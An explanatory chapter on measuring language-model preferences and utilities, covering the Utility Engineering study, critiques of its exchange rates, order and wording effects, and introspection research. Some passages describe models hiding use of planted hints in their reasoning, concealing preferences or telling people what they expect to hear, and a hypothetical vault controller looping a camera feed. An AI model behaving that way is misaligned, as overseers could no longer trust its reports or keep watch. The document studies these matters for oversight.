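To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a denominator of 1 for every pair. If the language model chooses A over B at a rate of 0.84, the gap between their means is about 1.0. If it chooses B over C at a rate of 0.69, the gap between B and C is about 0.5. The gap between A and C must then be 1.5, which predicts a rate of 0.93. An observed rate near 0.93 would mean that one scale describes all three choices, but a rate of 0.60 would mean that this model of the language model's preferences doesn't fit.

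Letting the variances differ wouldn't make the model fit these rates. The denominator for A and C can never exceed the sum of the other two denominators, so the predicted rate for A over C can't fall below 0.69, the smaller of the other two rates. But if the owner asked only 20 times, chance could explain the discrepancy, because a true rate of 0.69 will quite often produce 12 choices of A out of 20. Researchers therefore test the model on many pairs that they didn't use to fit it.

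The size of the gap between two utilities reflects how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other, not how much better that outcome is. If a model always picks $10,001 over $10,000, their utilities end up several standard deviations apart, even though the amounts differ by only a dollar. Gap sizes affect a planner's choices because it averages utilities. If C is worth 0, B 0.5 and A 1.5, an even gamble between A and C is worth 0.75, so the planner chooses it over B. If A were worth 0.8, the three outcomes would still have the same order, but the gamble would be worth 0.4 and the planner would choose B. To find out whether the gaps reflect how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another, researchers have to ask it about gambles too.

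### Testing 23 models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. Their 500 outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question ten times in each order.

There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and the team used 8,965 of them to fit 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The program chose most of these pairs as it went along, favouring outcomes with similar fitted means that it hadn't yet compared often. For testing, the team used other pairs chosen at random. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random:

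| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices that the fitted utilities predict | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |

Confidence is the share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in a pair. It is usually above 50% even for random answers, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly.

The fit was better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The most capable models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now more than two years old, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued.

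The team also asked about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models (the error had a correlation of −0.87 with the MMLU score). The trend was similar when the prompt left out the probabilities, so the model had to judge them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. This suggests that the gaps between utilities reflect more than the consistency of the model's choices, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the utilities in a planner.

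Another experiment used short stories in which a starting point leads to one of two endings. In one, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't. Larger models valued each starting point more in line with the endings it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the stories used implausible probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The models seem to have relied on what they had already learned about the world instead of calculating from the stated probabilities.

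The team also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, to see whether the utilities predict anything besides A-or-B answers. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. With many paintings to choose from, this is much better than chance, but a substantial share of the answers still didn't match the utilities.

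### Reading the fitted utilities from internal states

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict each outcome's fitted mean and variance from the internal state a model computes when it reads the outcome. In small models, the probes did little better than chance. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the utilities fitted directly to the answers.

A designer can combine the two ways of giving a planner a goal by asking the model questions to get labels, then using the labels to fit a probe that serves as a utility function over internal states. The probe can then score a new outcome without more questions. But if the model's answers depend on wording, or on what it expects an assistant to say, the probe will reflect that too. A stronger test would be to edit the internal states along the direction the probe found and check whether the model's choices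 change, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board.

### What is a life worth to GPT-4o?

The most contested results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates, which compare the lives of people from different countries. For each country, the team fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a · ln N + b

They then worked out how many people from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan.

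A ratio this large doesn't require a strong preference. In an invented example, a is 0.3 for both countries and the denominator in Thurstone's formula is 1. Saving ten people instead of one then adds about 0.69 (0.3 · ln 10) to the utility. If b is also 0.69 higher for Japan, saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving ten Americans, even though the model picks one Japanese person over one American only 75% of the time. It would also pick ten Americans over one American only 75% of the time. A ratio of 10 to 1 may therefore reflect the model's weak response to numbers as much as its response to nationality.

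In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested what happens when the model can abstain. They asked GPT-4o about every pair among the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored 0.50. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so they reproduced the inequality but not the exchange rates.

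GPT-4o may have no real preference among nationalities, and the forced choice may have magnified a slight association. Or the model may have learned to say that all lives are equal but would still favour some in practice. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny such a preference when asked outright. The neutral answers can't show which interpretation is right, because both experiments only ask for opinions. They do show that any single exchange rate a designer reports depends partly on which answers the designer allowed.

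### Order effects

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked a clear favourite, their answers depended heavily on the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude "B", whatever the letters stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. They give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between money and a car:

| Amount of money | Choice when the money is A | Choice when the car is A |
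|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | money | money |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $1,000 | car | car |

At $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders of the options. Averaging over the two orders gives a rate of 0.5, which correctly represents indifference. Across many models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices much better.

This is a good reason to average over both orders, whether the model picks a letter because it is indifferent or because of a habit that settles the choice when the options are nearly equal. But it doesn't address the results of Khan and colleagues, who also did this. Averaging would cancel out a habit of answering "A", and they still found differences between countries.

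### Wording

Mazeika and colleagues also varied how they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, changed the option labels, and put the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these versions.

One critic who reran some of the comparisons with the published code thought the models were misreading the question. "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" can sound like a choice between two pieces of news. Hearing that someone somewhere has recovered from an illness isn't surprising, while hearing that you will receive $30 is. In the critic's tests, GPT-4o mini preferred the $30 to saving a person's life 68% of the time when the money was option B, but almost never when it was option A. Averaged over both orders, it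 chose to save the person about 66% of the time, a gap of about 0.4. When the critic rewrote each option to include what would happen to the person or the money otherwise, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time in either order, a gap of over 3.

The same rewriting made the preferences among nationalities and religions much weaker in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. *Utility Engineering*'s first author replied that the team had meant the options to be read as news and compared with an assumed starting point, and that the rewritten options describe different states of the world. The first author also couldn't reproduce the preference for $30, and found that the model chose the person more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, the same prompt sometimes produced a preference for the money and sometimes for the person.

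The critic also objected that news about one person can imply something about everyone else. News that an American was cured of malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria has reached the United States. The first author answered that this doesn't apply to the experiment, which mentioned only terminal illness, something found everywhere. But the first author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and reported that exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

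The robustness checks and the criticism are compatible, because a correlation across varied outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as between an asteroid strike and a new kayak. The correlation can stay high while the much smaller differences between countries shrink or change direction, so a designer can trust the broad ranking more than any particular ratio.

Khan and colleagues found further instability when they gave a survey of public opinion to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the scale could therefore change the result of comparing a model's values with those of Brazil and Japan.

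### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it endorses when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions about detailed situations. The vault's owner could ask the controller whether protecting the diamond matters more than keeping the camera running, then give it a night's worth of alarms to see which it protects. Mazeika and colleagues say their own method mainly measures stated preferences.

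*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how much of the difference between models' stated values and their choices in detailed situations comes from the answers the questions allow. Researchers usually force a choice in both settings, which records a strong preference, a weak one and indifference in the same way. When models could give a neutral answer to the general questions but still had to choose in the situations, the ranking of their stated values correlated much more strongly with their choices. When they could also stay neutral about the situations, many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or became negative.

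Suppose, for example, that a model answers ten general questions and has a firm preference on only five. Its firm preferences predict its choices in detailed situations 90% of the time, and its forced answers to the other five questions predict them 50% of the time, so agreement across all ten is 70%. If the model can decline the five questions on which it has no firm preference, agreement rises to 90%. But if it can also decline nearly all the detailed situations, too few choices remain to rank its values. An agreement rate, whether low or high, is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the model could abstain.

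Decisions in a described situation aren't necessarily more stable than stated principles. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. They changed the question in four ways and counted the tones, out of six, for which the ratings changed significantly:

| Change to the question | Tones affected |
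|---|---|
| Rating the letters separately instead of side by side | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 3 |
| Playing a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach | 3 |
| Using a scale with four, five or six points | 5 |

These situations are still only described to the model. *Utility Engineering*'s first author argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does. The critic answered that no painting burns when a model answers a question about a museum fire, and that real work looks very different from a questionnaire. The first author's view is reasonable for a model that only gives advice, although people's requests for advice are longer and messier than the questions in the experiments. It is less convincing for a model that operates a vault, because that model also sends commands, which the owner can compare with its answers.

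### Does a model know its own preferences?

A model's answers might also be wrong because it doesn't know what it would do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access. You know whether you're hungry without watching yourself eat, while other people have to work it out from your behaviour. A language model would have privileged access to its preferences if it could report them better than an outsider with the same evidence. Without that access, a model might only describe what assistants like it usually prefer, and its answer wouldn't change if training gave it an unusual preference.

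*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an early test that Binder and colleagues published in 2024. They trained a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained a second model to predict the first one's answers from examples of its behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts. It doesn't treat the result as evidence that a model is aware of how it processes information. A model might predict its answer just by starting to work it out, which another model can't do as accurately. Such a prediction could be enough for checking preferences, as long as the described situation resembles the real one. But when Laine and colleagues asked models which of two equally suitable rules they would follow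 in a given case, every model did only slightly better than chance.

Models' explanations of their own answers are also unreliable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers planted hints about the answer to a question, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time.

A model's correct answer about itself doesn't prove that it has privileged access to its own internal states. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. Song and colleagues found that a model usually reported a low temperature when the prompt had asked for a factual sentence, and that another model given the same text guessed just as well. In a different test, models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched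 other models' probabilities. Some of the models in that test were small, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closest to the question about preferences. They trained models to make decisions using random weights, then asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights. For example, a model might learn to give a flat's daylight three times as much weight as its rent. The models couldn't guess random weights from common sense about what people like, and models without the training gave reports that were essentially unrelated to the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, which weren't visible in the separate conversations. But as *Can LLMs Introspect?* explains, training on the choices may have also stored a fact such as "I care about daylight",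 which the model then recalled without examining how it decides. Such a fact could become outdated if later training changed the model's choices but not its description of itself.

### Injecting a concept

In 2025 Lindsey at Anthropic tried to rule out such explanations with a method called concept injection. The experimenter adds a pattern of activity that represents some concept to the model's internal state, then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The conversation never mentions the concept, so the model can't infer it from the text. If the model reports the concept, the report must have come from the altered state.

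*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a follow-up to the 2025 experiments, treats them as a demonstration of privileged access, but its title suggests an important limit. If a model can detect that something changed but can't reliably detect what changed, its reports are of little use for learning preferences, because the owner needs to know whether the controller values the diamond or the picture. The follow-up also mentions evidence that models may suppress signs of introspection in their answers, while the signs remain visible in the probabilities of possible words. A plain yes or no may therefore hide information, as with the activation oracles in the previous section.

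*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses some of the same internal computation to describe a decision as to make it, rather than judging whether the report sounds right. This could help with Plunkett's experiment, since a model that only recalls a stored fact about daylight might use quite different parts of the network for that than for making its decisions. Even if the computation is shared, the report could be inaccurate, because the model could make mistakes in the later steps that put the result into words.

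The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. So even if a model shows privileged access in another kind of self-report, a designer can't assume it has the same access to its preferences.

### Checking the model

An owner who wants to check the controller's preferences needs evidence that its answers predict what it does when it has control. A good fit on forced choices isn't enough, because a model can give perfectly consistent answers that have no influence on its actions. The owner could first ask the controller to rank the three vault outcomes, then put it in charge of a vault with an imitation diamond and give it a chance to loop the video. The test is more informative if the controller can't tell it's being tested. It should also include tempting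 and unfamiliar situations, because a bad preference would do the most damage there.

Researchers can check whether such questions work by first giving a model a known preference. Plunkett's random weights are one example. In another, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. These results support asking about preferences that training has instilled and that the model has no reason to hide. They provide much less support for asking a model that has learned to conceal a preference, or one that, like the human simulator, tells people what they expect to hear. For such models, researchers would need examples of a model acting on a hidden preference and denying it.

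### Learning what people want

Using a model's answers as a guide to people's values requires evidence that the answers match those the people concerned would give, including on outcomes they haven't yet considered. For this use, it doesn't matter whether the model has privileged access to its own preferences or acts on them. It also makes more sense to ask the model what those people would prefer than what it prefers itself. The model's task is then to predict their judgments, as with approval.

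Agreement among models is weak evidence for this, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes about people. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggested that overlapping training data might be the cause.

Khan and colleagues prompted the five models to answer 180 survey questions as people from each of 15 countries would. They divided the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers by the average distance between the answers from different countries. A ratio of 1 would mean that a model's answers were no further from a country's answers than another country's were. The ratio was 6.14 with an ordinary prompt and 1.94 with a prompt that a program had optimised using half of the human answers. In this test, the owner could have learned more about Japanese opinion by asking people in Brazil than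 by asking a model to answer as a Japanese person. The large improvement also suggests that results from the ordinary prompt greatly understated what the models could do.

Training can bring a model's choices closer to a chosen group's. Mazeika and colleagues used a larger model to simulate a citizens' assembly. The simulated citizens had profiles drawn from US census data, and six of them voted on each question. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reproduce the votes, and its agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions it hadn't trained on. No actual citizens voted, so the team calls the experiment a proof of concept. To use the trained model as a guide to what people want, a designer would still have to ask real people a sample of the same questions.
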